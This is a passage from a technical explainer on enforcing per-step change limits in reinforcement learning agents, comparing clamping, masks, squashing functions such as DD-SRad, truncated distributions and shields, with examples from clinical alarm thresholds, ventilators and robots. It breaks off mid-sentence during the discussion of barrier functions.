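Clamping raises proposals of 80% and 86% to 89%, so both lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose the best threshold for the next hour is 90% and the agent proposes 86%. Raising the proposal to 87% changes nothing, so the agent gets no sign that higher proposals are better until they pass 89%.

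Where the problem appears depends on how the designer builds the clamp into training. If the clamp counts as part of the environment, the critic learns the same value for 80%, 86% and 89%. Its estimates are flat below 89%, and their slope, which should guide the policy, is zero. If the clamp is the last layer of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed settings, but the policy's gradient must pass through the clamp:

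$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_t}\cdot\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial u_t}\cdot\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial\theta}.$$

The middle factor is 1 when the proposal is inside the allowed interval and 0 when it is outside. A proposal of 86% is outside, so the product is 0.

In practice, learning may continue. A neural network's estimates are rarely exactly flat, and Markgraf and colleagues suggest that such imperfections can help. Random exploration also helps when the proposals are close to the allowed interval. With a standard deviation of 1 point, about one proposal in six is above 89% when the average is 88%, but only about one in 740 when the average is 86%.

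The projection can be placed in the environment or in the policy. Both arrangements have the same best achievable return, and for some algorithms with random policies they produce identical updates. Markgraf and colleagues also tested TD3, whose policy always makes the same choice in the same state. Putting the projection in the environment worked better in three of four simulated tasks. In one of these, steadying a quadrotor drone, the average return was −49.4 with the projection in the environment and −66.3 with it in the policy. Extra terms in the training loss closed the gap, but the versions with the projection in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Most of that time was spent differentiating through a solver, which a plain clamp doesn't need.

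A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for the correction, $w(u_t - a_t)^2$, from the reward. The penalty is $9w$ for a proposal of 86% and $81w$ for one of 80%, so the agent has a reason to move towards 89%. Unlike a penalty on the change itself, this one is zero for any change within the limit. In theory it shouldn't alter the best behaviour, because the agent can propose 89% and get the same result without a penalty.

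The results with TD3 are less clear-cut. This table gives averages for the projection in the environment, without the penalty and with $w = 2$, the highest weight in the study. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Corrections, no penalty | Return, no penalty | Corrections, $w=2$ | Return, $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadying a quadrotor | 194 | −49.4 | 46 | −42.8 |
| Managing a building's energy | 17 | −16.1 | 0 | −20.9 |
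| Steering around obstacles | 84 | −34.2 | 97 | −48.1 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.01 | −11.5 | 0 | −45.5 |

The penalty helped the quadrotor, although the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. It did the most harm to the pendulum, where there was almost nothing to correct. With another algorithm, A2C, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the pendulum agent's return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156. A designer therefore has to tune the weight for each task. The projection in these tests guarded against unsafe future states, as a shield does, so the results may differ for a limit on the size of each change.

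Other remedies replace the clamp's rule of moving a proposal to the nearest allowed value. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) lists several. Squashing, which Liao and colleagues compared with clamping, maps different proposals to different executed settings.

### Learning from proposed or executed settings

After each step, the program stores what happened so that the critic can learn from it. It can label the experience with the proposal (86%) or with the executed setting (89%). Using the executed setting works badly with a common way of updating the policy, even though it seems like the more accurate label.

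Kasaura and colleagues compared 13 algorithms on four simulated robots with limits on quantities such as the joints' torque and total power. They tested two versions of TD3, one that learned from proposed actions and one that learned from executed actions. On a walking robot with limits on both power and torque, the version that learned from proposed actions earned an average reward of 3,959, and the other earned 856. On a running robot with a power limit, the rewards were 8,255 and 6,062, respectively. The two versions performed similarly on a robot arm with a loose power limit, probably because the limit rarely applied.

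The second version failed because its critic was trained only on executed actions, but the algorithm used the critic's slope at the proposed action. In the alarm example, a critic trained only on thresholds between 89% and 91% would have to extrapolate to estimate the value of 86%. If that estimate is too high, the policy shifts toward even lower thresholds, and no experience corrects the error because the monitor never goes directly from its current threshold to 86%.

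A critic that learns from proposed actions has a flat region instead, which is less harmful. Adding a penalty for violations raised the walking robot's reward slightly, to 4,102. Kasaura and colleagues concluded that learning from proposals is a good baseline, especially with a penalty, and that differentiating through a solver was not clearly better, though it took much longer to run. Their limits applied to each action separately, not to the change from one action to the next.

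When the size of each change is limited, a critic that learns from proposals also needs the previous executed setting, because the same proposal can lead to different executed settings. With a limit of one percentage point, a proposed threshold of 86% becomes 89% if the current threshold is 90%, but stays at 86% if the current threshold is 87%. The program should therefore store the previous executed setting, the proposal and the new executed setting.

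Algorithms such as PPO need the proposed action rather than the corrected one, because they update the policy using the probability of the action it chose. If a policy's proposals centre on 86% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a corrected value of 89% is six standard deviations away, and the policy would almost never have chosen it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that algorithms which learn from other policies' data can use either action, because they can treat the corrected one as an expert's.

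### Clamping during training or only afterwards

An agent trained in simulation without the clamp may learn behavior that becomes dangerous once the clamp is applied on the ward. For example, it may learn to keep the threshold at 86% to reduce noise and raise it to 92% at the first sign of trouble, but with the clamp that increase takes six hours.

Training through the clamp doesn't have to lower the agent's final performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for any filter that leaves safe actions alone and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place, and the resulting policy, run through the same filter, does as well as the best policy that is always safe. The proof requires training to start from a safe state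 and the filter to stay the same throughout. A clamp fits this description if the state includes the previous setting. However, the proof doesn't cover how long learning takes, and the best policy under a badly chosen δ may still be poor.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the difference on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. Their filter predicts the drone's path, so it does more than a clamp. An agent that trained without the filter scored 222.1 out of a possible 250 on its own, but 200.2 once they added the filter. Agents that trained with the filter and a moderate penalty for corrections scored 214.1 with it, and their commands changed less than half as much from moment to moment. They broke the limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for the agent without the filter. (The filter itself tolerated small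 violations so that it could always find an answer.)

However, much of the gain in the score was available without the filter. An agent that trained with only a small penalty for breaking the limits scored 210.3 once the filter was added. On a real drone, an agent with neither measure scored 263.5 out of 375, one with a penalty for violations scored 311.7, and one that trained with the filter scored 316.1. The stronger reason to train with a filter is therefore safety during training, which matters most when an agent learns on real equipment or real patients.

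A filter can also speed up learning. In MathWorks' software example *Train Reinforcement Learning Agent with Constraint Enforcement*, an agent learned to move a ball towards a target in 40 episodes with a filter and about 90 without one. But without the filter, an episode ended early whenever the ball left its track. Breaking a change limit doesn't have to end an episode, so a clamp may not bring the same benefit.

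Recent robotics work tends to use the same filter in training and deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls this critical, because the policy can then learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also uses the same filter in both stages, but has no safety term in the reward and relies on the policy to adapt to the filter's corrections.

### When the agent relies on the clamp

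An agent that trains with a clamp may never learn the limit. Since the clamp gives proposals of 80% and 89% the same effect, the agent can always propose 80% to lower the threshold and 100% to raise it. The threshold then moves by a full point every hour until it reaches the end of its range. If a designer later raised δ from 1 to 3, the threshold would move by 3 points an hour, with no change in the policy. If the clamp failed, the monitor would receive the unclamped proposal of 80% or 100%.

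Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested for this by removing the filter after training. The average score fell from 212.6 to 11.2 with a weight of 0.1 on the correction penalty, and from 214.1 to 31.2 with a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, the average was 210.7 both with and without the filter, although it varied much more between runs without it. Even at that weight, the drone broke its limits without the filter, so a penalty for corrections doesn't make the filter unnecessary.

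A designer can detect this reliance by logging the correction rate, the share of steps at which the clamp changes the proposal:

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\text{number of steps with } u_t \ne a_t}{\text{number of steps}}.$$

Executed settings alone don't show the problem, because a fall from 90% to 89% looks the same whether the agent proposed 89% or 80%. The log should also include the size and direction of each correction and the limit that caused it. If the clamp corrects 22 of 24 proposals a day for all kinds of patients, the policy has probably settled on extreme proposals. If the corrections are rare, upward and mostly in the hours before real deteriorations, δ is probably too small for a rescue. If the threshold is at 85% and the agent keeps proposing 80%, the range limit is causing the corrections, and the reward may favour keeping the alarm silent.

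A low correction rate is harder to interpret if the agent was trained with a penalty for corrections. Such an agent learns not to propose large changes even when a patient needs one, so its log may no longer show that the limit is too tight. In the pendulum task, the agent with the heaviest penalty needed no corrections and had the worst return of the TD3 agents. One way to keep this information is to compute what a second policy, trained without the limit and not connected to the monitor, would have proposed in the same state.

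## Building the change limit into the agent's choices

A designer can build the change limit into the policy so that the agent can choose only allowed changes. A clamp instead corrects a forbidden proposal after the agent makes it.

### Masks for discrete steps

If the agent picks from a list of settings, a mask removes the forbidden ones before each choice. Suppose a monitor accepts whole percentages from 85% to 92% and its oxygen threshold is now 90%. With δ = 1, the mask leaves 89%, 90% and 91%. An agent that estimates a value for each option takes the best of the three. For an agent that gives each option a probability, the mask sets the forbidden probabilities to zero and scales up the others:

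$$p(a) = \frac{m_a\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b\,e^{z_b}},$$

where $z_a$ is the network's score for option $a$, and $m_a$ is 1 if the option is allowed and 0 if it isn't.

A mask and a clamp can produce different settings, because the allowed setting nearest to the highest-valued one isn't always the best allowed setting. Suppose the critic assigns its highest value, 5.0, to a threshold of 86%, but the only allowed thresholds are 89%, 90% and 91%, with values of 3.9, 4.2 and 3.0. A clamp moves the agent's choice from 86% to 89%, the nearest allowed threshold. With a mask, the agent chooses 90%, which has the highest value of the three.

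The mask also belongs in the target from which the critic learns:

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a' \text{ allowed}} Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

If the maximum covered every setting, the critic's value for a threshold of 85% would include the benefit of jumping to 92% an hour later, which the agent can't do.

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, applied a mask to ventilator settings, using the records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions for COVID-19. Every hour, their agent chooses the pressure left in the lungs at the end of a breath (PEEP) and the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in (FiO₂). They divided each setting into ranges. The agent can move each setting up or down by at most one range and can change both at once. It can recommend stopping ventilation only from certain combinations of settings, but it can start ventilation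 at any combination.

Moving by one range can change the setting by very different amounts. If the current FiO₂ range is 40–60% and the next ends at 80%, a step up could mean going from 59% to 61% or from 40% to 80%.

The researchers trained 69,120 models and applied the restriction only to the resulting policies, so the critics' value estimates may have included actions that a restricted agent can't take. A mask also can't correct a badly balanced reward. Of the 138,240 policies the researchers evaluated on past records, 17,182 performed well, but 44% of those did worse when the researchers changed the balance between short-term rewards, such as better gas exchange, and final outcomes, such as survival.

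A mask also doesn't limit how often the agent changes a setting. VentAI, an earlier ventilator agent, consistently recommended more changes per patient than clinicians made, according to *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*. A designer could extend the mask to forbid any change for a few hours after the last one. The state would then have to include the time since that change.

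Masks become unwieldy when an agent adjusts many settings at once. If each setting can go down, hold or go up, two settings have 9 combinations, and the ten joints of the simulated H1 humanoid would have 59,049. Robots therefore usually need policies with continuous outputs.

### Increments and multiplicative steps

The simplest continuous version has the network output a number $x$ between −1 and 1, which the program multiplies by δ and adds to the previous setting:

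$$a_t = a_{t-1} + \delta x.$$

This formula enforces the change limit but not the range limit. From 91.5%, an output of 1 gives 92.5%, which is above the ceiling of 92%. A clamp at the ceiling would fix this, but then every output above 0.5 would have the same effect.

The limit can also apply to the ratio between one setting and the next. Avanzi, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, trained an agent to estimate how much an insurer still has to pay on each open claim. In every period, which could be a quarter of a year, the agent updates its previous estimate:

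$$c_t = c_{t-1}\,e^{x}, \qquad -\ln K \le x \le \ln K.$$

With $K = 2$, the estimate can at most double or halve in one period. After $n$ periods it is within a factor of $K^n$ of where it started. Working with logarithms makes the two directions symmetrical, so a doubling and a halving cancel out. Limits of plus and minus 50% are not symmetrical in this way, since an estimate of 100 that rose by half and then fell by half would end at 75.

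Under such a limit, a bad starting value can take a long time to correct. Avanzi and colleagues give the example of a claim worth \$1,000 that starts with an estimate of \$1 million. With $K = 2$, the agent needs ten periods to correct the estimate, or two and a half years if it updates quarterly. They therefore chose the first estimate for each claim carefully.

$K = 2$ often worked better than larger values. The researchers suggest that a wider choice of steps made learning less stable, and that the data contained too little information for the agent to use the extra freedom well. In testing, the trained agent rarely reached the bounds. Most of its adjustments were close to zero, and the large ones came mainly in the first periods of a claim, when uncertainty was greatest. The researchers conclude that the limit mostly stabilized learning and hardly restricted the finished policy.

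However, their reward also favours small adjustments, so the agent had a second reason to stay away from the bounds. The claims were synthetic as well, and an estimate does not affect a claim's outcome, whereas a dose changes the patient. A dose limit that an agent rarely reaches may therefore still matter in the few hours when the agent reaches it.

Multiplicative steps suit quantities for which proportional changes matter more than absolute ones. Doubling a drug dose of 0.4 adds four times as much drug as doubling a dose of 0.1, so a designer may want an absolute limit as well. Multiplicative steps also can't raise a dose from zero or reduce a positive dose to zero, so the agent needs separate actions to start and stop the drug.

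### Squashing an output into the allowed interval

A squashing function accepts any number from the network and returns a setting inside the allowed interval. Liao and colleagues designed one for change limits, which they call dynamic decoupled spherical radial squashing (DD-SRad). It starts from the function

$$f(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1+u^2}},$$

where $u$ is the network's output. Since $\sqrt{1+u^2}$ is always larger than $|u|$, the result is always between −1 and 1. The method multiplies it by the largest move possible in the chosen direction, $R$, and adds the previous setting:

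$$a = a_{\text{prev}} + R\,\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+u^2}}, \qquad R = \begin{cases}\min(\delta,\; a_{\max}-a_{\text{prev}}) & \text{if } u>0,\\ \min(\delta,\; a_{\text{prev}}-a_{\min}) & \text{if } u<0.\end{cases}$$

If $u$ is 0, the setting does not change. Suppose δ is 1 and the network outputs $u = 1$, for which $f(u)$ is about 0.71. From 90%, the ceiling is 2 points away, so $R$ is 1 and the new threshold is 90.71%. From 91.5%, the ceiling is only half a point away, so $R$ is 0.5 and the new threshold is 91.85%.

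Both limits hold. If $u$ is positive, the setting rises by $R f(u)$, which is at least 0 and at most $R$. Because $R$ is at most δ, the change limit holds. Because $R$ is also at most $a_{\max}-a_{\text{prev}}$, the new setting is at most $a_{\max}$, and it can't be below $a_{\min}$ because it hasn't fallen. The same argument with the directions reversed covers negative values of $u$.

The proof assumes that the previous setting was inside the range. If a nurse had set the threshold to 94%, $a_{\max}-a_{\text{prev}}$ would be −2, and so would $R$ for any positive $u$. A request to raise the threshold would then lower it by up to 2 points, which breaks the change limit. The program has to handle an out-of-range setting before it applies the formula.

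Rounding the threshold down to whole percentages would also let it fall but never rise. The function approaches its limits without reaching them, so from 90% the agent can choose 90.99% but not 91%. If the monitor rounds down, every attempted increase leaves the threshold at 90%, while the slightest decrease takes it to 89%. Rounding to the nearest whole number avoids this.

### How quickly the slope fades

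The reason to prefer squashing to a clamp is that its slope never becomes exactly zero while there is room to move, so the critic's advice can still reach the network. Differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial u} = \frac{R}{(1+u^2)^{3/2}}.$$

For large $u$, this slope shrinks roughly as $1/u^3$. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a more common squashing function, shrinks exponentially. The table gives both slopes as multiples of $R$.

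| Network output $u$ | DD-SRad | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.0075 | 0.00018 |
| 10 | 0.00099 | 0.000000008 |

With an output of 10, a network that uses tanh gets almost no signal to correct it, whereas one that uses DD-SRad still gets a weak signal. DD-SRad's signal also weakens near the ends of the range, because $R$ shrinks with the remaining room. At exactly 92%, $R$ is 0 for any positive $u$, so the slope is zero, as with a clamp.

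To keep $u$ small, Liao and colleagues add a penalty of $\lambda u^2$ to the training loss, with λ = 0.005. This also penalises large changes. If the agent uses a share $c$ of the available move, then

$$u^2 = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2}.$$

The value of $u^2$ is 0.33 when the agent uses half of the available move, 4.3 when it uses 90% and 49 when it uses 99%. A rescue that needs the full δ for several hours would receive the largest penalties, so a designer should check that the agent still uses almost all of δ when a patient needs it.

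The best weight depends on how tight the limits are. On a simulated four-legged robot with loose limits, weights from 0.001 to 1 worked about equally well, while 0.0001 lowered the return by about 20%. With tight limits, 0.01 worked best, and a weight of 1 was so strong that the robot used only about a fifth of each limit.

### Why a box beats a ball

An earlier squashing method from Kasaura and colleagues keeps the combined change inside a ball, instead of the box that separate limits allow. If the ball must stay within every joint's limit, its radius can't exceed the smallest limit.

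Take two joints with limits of 0.2 and 0.5. The box measures 0.4 by 1.0, so its area is 0.4. A circle with a radius of 0.2 has an area of about 0.126, so the box is about 3.2 times as large. For $d$ joints, the ratio of the volumes is

$$\frac{V_{\text{box}}}{V_{\text{ball}}} = \Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2}+1\right)\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)^{d} \times \prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta^i}{\delta_{\min}},$$

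where $\delta_{\min}$ is the tightest limit and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The product after the multiplication sign comes from applying the tightest limit to every joint, and is 2.5 in this example. The part before the sign comes from the corners that a ball can't reach, and is about 1.27.

Both factors grow quickly with the number of joints. For a robot with four joints limited to 0.2 and four limited to 0.5, the factors are about 39 and 63, so the box has nearly 2,500 times the volume of the ball. Stretching the ball to match each joint's limit would remove only the factor of 39.

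A robot's performance doesn't fall in proportion to the lost volume, since the robot may not need most of the box. For a one-legged hopper with limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the box has about 12 times the volume of the ball. With one learning algorithm, the hopper's average return was only 16% lower with the ball than with DD-SRad.

Liao and colleagues also describe an optional backup that scales down all the changes together if the length of the vector of changes exceeds that of the vector of limits. For the eight-joint robot, the limit vector's length is about 1.08. A fault could therefore move a single joint by 1.0, five times its limit of 0.2, without triggering the backup. Clamping each joint's change separately would prevent this.

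The box is the right shape only when the limits are independent. For example, two infusion pumps with a limit on their combined change need a different mapping, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that DD-SRad doesn't cover such cases.

### DD-SRad in simulation

Liao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots: the four-legged Ant, the 17-joint Humanoid, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. They used two learning algorithms, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its choices. They trained each combination of robot and algorithm five times from different random starts.

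The table compares DD-SRad with a clamp and with a version that uses tanh but the same $R$. The clamp came with a penalty for forbidden proposals. Each figure is the average return, with the standard deviation across the five runs.

| Robot and algorithm | Clamp | tanh | DD-SRad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, SAC | 1,998 ± 125 | 2,719 ± 174 | 3,112 ± 788 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,204 ± 176 | 4,868 ± 267 | 5,620 ± 215 |
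| HalfCheetah, SAC | 3,796 ± 59 | 4,205 ± 231 | 4,290 ± 682 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,319 ± 208 | 2,334 ± 276 | 2,610 ± 183 |
| Ant, TD3 | 2,917 ± 289 | 3,484 ± 781 | 4,260 ± 176 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,291 ± 119 | 5,313 ± 341 | 5,498 ± 203 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 3,641 ± 681 | 4,000 ± 318 | 4,329 ± 529 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,256 ± 196 | 2,712 ± 228 | 3,312 ± 384 |

DD-SRad had the highest average in all eight rows, and in eight further tests where all of a robot's joints had the same limit. That is unlikely to be luck, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. On Ant with SAC, DD-SRad clearly beats the clamp, but its lead over tanh is only half of DD-SRad's standard deviation. On Hopper with TD3, DD-SRad and the clamp are nearly tied.

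The comparison may also be a little unfair to the clamp, because Liao and colleagues gave its penalty a weight equivalent to the one in DD-SRad, which may not be the best weight for a clamp. They also state that DD-SRad matches or exceeds the return of an unconstrained robot, but their results tables contain no unconstrained runs.

The paper attributes DD-SRad's lead over tanh to its slope fading more slowly. That holds at equal values of $u$, but not at equal changes in the setting. When a joint uses 99% of its available move, the slope is $0.020R$ with tanh and $0.0028R$ with DD-SRad. Which comparison matters depends on how large the networks' outputs become during training, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

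DD-SRad was also the best of the six methods in the H1's test on rough ground, although the robot still fell in 48.7% of episodes. It fell in 58.7% with tanh, 70.2% with the clamp, and 100% with a ball sized to the tightest limit.

On flat ground, Unitree's other humanoid, the G1, fell in 0.3% of episodes with DD-SRad and 5.7% with the clamp. DD-SRad also followed the commanded speed more closely, with an error of 0.138 metres per second against 0.224. Liao and colleagues attribute this gap to the clamp's vanishing gradient. However, with a clamp but no penalty, the robot never fell and its error was 0.139, although its return was lower. The penalty may therefore have contributed more to the falls and the speed error than the clamp did.

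All of these robots were simulated, so the tests don't show how well DD-SRad works with worn motors or delayed commands. The limits would still hold with PPO, but Liao and colleagues expect DD-SRad to help less with that algorithm, which learns from a single noisy score for the whole action instead of a separate slope for each joint.

### Cutting off a policy's distribution

Many policies choose at random from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A truncated distribution cuts off the parts of the curve outside the allowed interval and scales up the rest, so that the total probability is 1 again:

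$$p(a) = \frac{g(a)}{G(h)-G(\ell)} \quad \text{for } \ell \le a \le h.$$

Here $g$ is the original curve, $G(x)$ is the probability under $g$ of a value up to $x$, and $\ell$ and $h$ are the lowest and highest allowed settings.

Suppose the oxygen threshold is at 90%, so the agent may choose between 89% and 91%, and the policy's curve is centred on 88% with a standard deviation of 1 point. A clamp would return exactly 89% about 84% of the time. The truncated policy keeps exploring because it spreads its choices over the interval, with half of them above 89.4%.

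The learning algorithm has to account for the cut. Suppose the agent chooses 89.2% and the hour goes better than expected. Under the original curve, moving the centre up from 88% would make 89.2% more likely. But with the cut, the average executed setting is already about 89.5%, so the centre should move down. An algorithm that ignores the cut moves it in the wrong direction. These errors would cancel out over many samples if the critic were perfect, but the critic is imperfect while it is still learning.

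*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* tested the correction on two navigation tasks and a simulated quadrotor, with ten training runs for each algorithm. When the limits form an interval, the correction has an exact formula and takes little extra computing time. On the quadrotor, SAC with the exact formula was among the best methods, while SAC without the correction learned nothing. More complicated sets of allowed actions require approximations, which did not always help. With PPO on the quadrotor, one uncorrected version did slightly better than the approximate ones.

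After training, designers often replace random choices with the most likely one. For a truncated normal distribution, the most likely choice is the centre of the original curve if it lies within the allowed interval, and otherwise the end of the interval nearest to it. The finished policy then behaves exactly as if the centre had been clamped to the interval, so truncation helps only during training.

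The tests did not limit the change from one action to the next. Adapting the method would mean adding the previous setting to the state and recalculating $\ell$ and $h$ at every step, which is easy for an interval. Liao and colleagues discuss truncation as a parallel approach to their own but did not compare the two experimentally.

### Drawing again until a choice is allowed

Another way to sample from a truncated distribution is to draw from the original distribution and discard every forbidden result. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) uses this approach, called ARAM. The program only has to check whether a proposed action is allowed, so the method works with limits of almost any shape and can be added to any standard learning algorithm.

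The drawback is that getting an allowed draw can take a long time. With the curve centred on 86%, the program needs about 740 draws on average, and if the policy moves further from the allowed settings, the program could keep drawing indefinitely. A low acceptance rate also makes the policy explore the allowed settings poorly. ARAM therefore trains the agent with a second objective meant to raise the acceptance rate.

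That second objective can't guarantee an answer within a fixed time. The study of truncated distributions proposes stopping after 100 failed draws and switching to a slower method with a predictable running time. When the change limit is the only constraint, a simpler fallback is to leave the setting unchanged. For a single threshold, a program can avoid rejection by picking a random number between $G(\ell)$ and $G(h)$ and looking up the corresponding setting.

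### Limits on acceleration and jerk

A robot's joint has limits on its position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Because of the limits on acceleration and jerk, a moving joint needs time to brake, so holding still is not always an option.

The alarm threshold would have the same problem if its rate of change had to vary gradually. Suppose each change may differ from the previous one by at most 0.5 points. If the threshold has just risen by 1 point to 91.7%, it must rise by at least another 0.5 points, to 92.2%, which is above the ceiling, so no allowed setting is left. The agent would have had to slow down an hour earlier to avoid this.

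Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, solves this by looking ahead. At every step, the program calculates the highest and lowest accelerations, $\ddot q_{\max}$ and $\ddot q_{\min}$, from which the joint can still continue without breaking any of its four limits. The agent's output $x$, between −1 and 1, selects a point between them:

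$$\ddot q = \ddot q_{\min} + \frac{1+x}{2}\,(\ddot q_{\max} - \ddot q_{\min}).$$

An output of 0.5, for example, selects an acceleration three-quarters of the way from the minimum to the maximum. Each extreme belongs to a complete trajectory that brings the joint to rest within its limits. Every choice in between is also safe, because its trajectory stays between those two, and it leaves at least one safe way to continue at the next step.

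Kiemel compared this mapping with penalties on a simulated industrial arm with seven joints. The task was to keep the joints moving as fast as possible, and each method produced 1,000 trajectories of five seconds. One penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half of its position or speed limit. The other removed the whole reward whenever a joint exceeded a limit. With 240 decisions a second, the results were:

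| Method | Average speed (share of maximum) | Trajectories that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.92 | 0% |
| Built-in limits | 0.91 | 0% |
| Gradual penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| Loss of the whole reward | 0.71 | 52.7% |

The built-in limits were safer and faster. With 20 decisions a second, the arm still reached 0.88 without any violations. The task favours this method because the best strategy is to run close to the limits, and the gradual penalty begins far below them. Even so, the arm that lost its whole reward for a violation broke a limit in more than half of its trajectories.

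Kiemel also tested the mapping on a real industrial arm, which balanced a ball on a plate while following a path. The guarantee covers the commanded movement, so it depends on the motors following those commands accurately. It also covers only the joints, so a movement can stay within all four limits and still drive the arm into a table. Preventing that requires checking where the movement leads.

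## Shields that check where the allowed changes lead

The outcome can be unsafe even if every change is within the limit. Suppose an agent controls the flow of water into a tank. At each step the level $x$ rises by the inflow $a$. The level must stay at or below 10, and the inflow may change by at most 1 per step. The level is now 8 and the last inflow was 3. The lowest inflow the change limit allows is 2, which takes the level to 10. The next inflow can't be lower than 1, which takes the level to 11.

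To avoid this, the agent had to slow down sooner. After an inflow of $a$, the lowest allowed inflows are $a-\delta$, $a-2\delta$ and so on down to zero. If $a$ is a multiple of δ, they add up to $a(a-\delta)/(2\delta)$, so the level can stay within its limit only if

$$x + \frac{a(a-\delta)}{2\delta} \le 10.$$

| Last inflow | Highest safe level, δ = 1 | Highest safe level, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
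| 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | None |

The room needed grows roughly with the square of the inflow, like a car's braking distance, and a tighter change limit makes it longer. With δ = 0.5, even an empty tank would overflow after an inflow of 4. (If $a$ isn't a multiple of δ, the formula gives slightly too little room, so the program should add up the inflows one by one.)

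With δ = 1, a level of 8 is safe after an inflow of 2 but not after an inflow of 3. The safe set must therefore consist of pairs of a level and the inflow that led to it.

A shield checks whether a proposal leads to a safe pair of level and inflow. Suppose the tank starts empty, the agent uses whole-number inflows, and it always proposes the largest allowed increase. Inflows of 1, 2 and 3 bring the level to 6, and the agent then proposes 4. The shield applies the formula to the level and inflow that would result. An inflow of 4 gives a peak level of 16, 3 gives 12 and 2 gives 9, so the shield cuts the inflow to 2, even though the level is still 4 below the limit of 10. Inflows of 1, 1 and 0 follow, and the level stops at 10. A program that checked only the next level would have accepted the inflow of 4, because 6 + 4 = 10, and the level would have reached 16 before the inflow could fall to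 zero.

A set is control invariant if, from every point in it, some allowed action keeps the system in the set. Oh and colleagues prove that no policy can stay safe forever from a point outside the largest such set. From a point inside, a policy stays safe only if every possible result of each action it may take is also in the set. The main shield designs differ in how they find this set or avoid having to find it.

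### Shields computed from a formal model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One such rule, from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), forbids the agent from choosing a particular action in three consecutive states. The designer also supplies a simplified model of what each action can lead to. A program then uses the rule and the model to work out which actions are safe in each state.

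For the tank, with whole-number inflows up to 4 and δ = 1, the program can work backwards. It deletes every pair with a level above 10, then goes through the list repeatedly, each time deleting the pairs from which every allowed inflow leads to a deleted pair. The first pass, for example, deletes a level of 10 after an inflow of 2, because the next inflow is at least 1. Every allowed inflow from a level of 8 after an inflow of 3 now leads to a deleted pair, so the second pass deletes this pair too. The third pass deletes a level of 5 after an inflow of 4, and the fourth deletes nothing. The remaining pairs are exactly those that satisfy the formula, but the procedure also works for systems that have no such formula.

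The shield depends only on the rule and the model, so it can protect any learning algorithm. In the original experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases the shield improved learning. The method's main downside, according to the paper, is that it needs a model of unsafe actions.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) describes a later design for drones that does its calculation during flight. It computes the region that the drone could reach after a proposed action. It allows the action if this region contains no obstacle and the drone could return from anywhere in it to its present state. Otherwise, a replacement controller chooses the action. Since the present state is safe, a drone that can always return to it can't fly into a trap. The test is stricter than necessary for some systems. For a tank that can't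 drain, it would forbid all filling, because the level could never return to where it was.

### Learned safety layers

A shield can also learn the effect of each action from data. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) added a safety layer to an agent's policy. The layer predicts how an action will change a safety signal, such as the tank's level, at the next step. It treats this relationship as linear, so the smallest sufficient correction is easy to calculate. In one task, a simulated spaceship had to avoid the walls of a corridor. The layer corrected its course less often as training went on, which suggests that the agent was learning to avoid the walls by itself.

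The layer's weakness is that it checks only one step ahead, so even with perfect predictions it would accept the inflow of 4 at level 6. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried the method on their drone tasks, training did not converge. They thought this was probably because the tasks had many dimensions and safety was hard to ensure.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps the straight-line correction but replaces the one-step signal with a critic that estimates safety over a longer horizon. In one version, a model predicts the next state and the critic scores it. Model errors can point the correction in the wrong direction, for example by raising the inflow when the shield should lower it to protect the tank. Another version avoids the model by giving the critic the action directly, but the correction is still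 only as good as what the critic has learned. *FAITH* also depends on learning, because it trains a neural network to output the corrected action in one pass, and its guarantee holds only up to learning errors.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A filter based on it limits how fast $h$ may shrink, so the system slows down as it approaches the edge. In a version for discrete steps, $h$ may lose at most a share κ of its value per step. For the tank, with $h = 10 - x$, this gives

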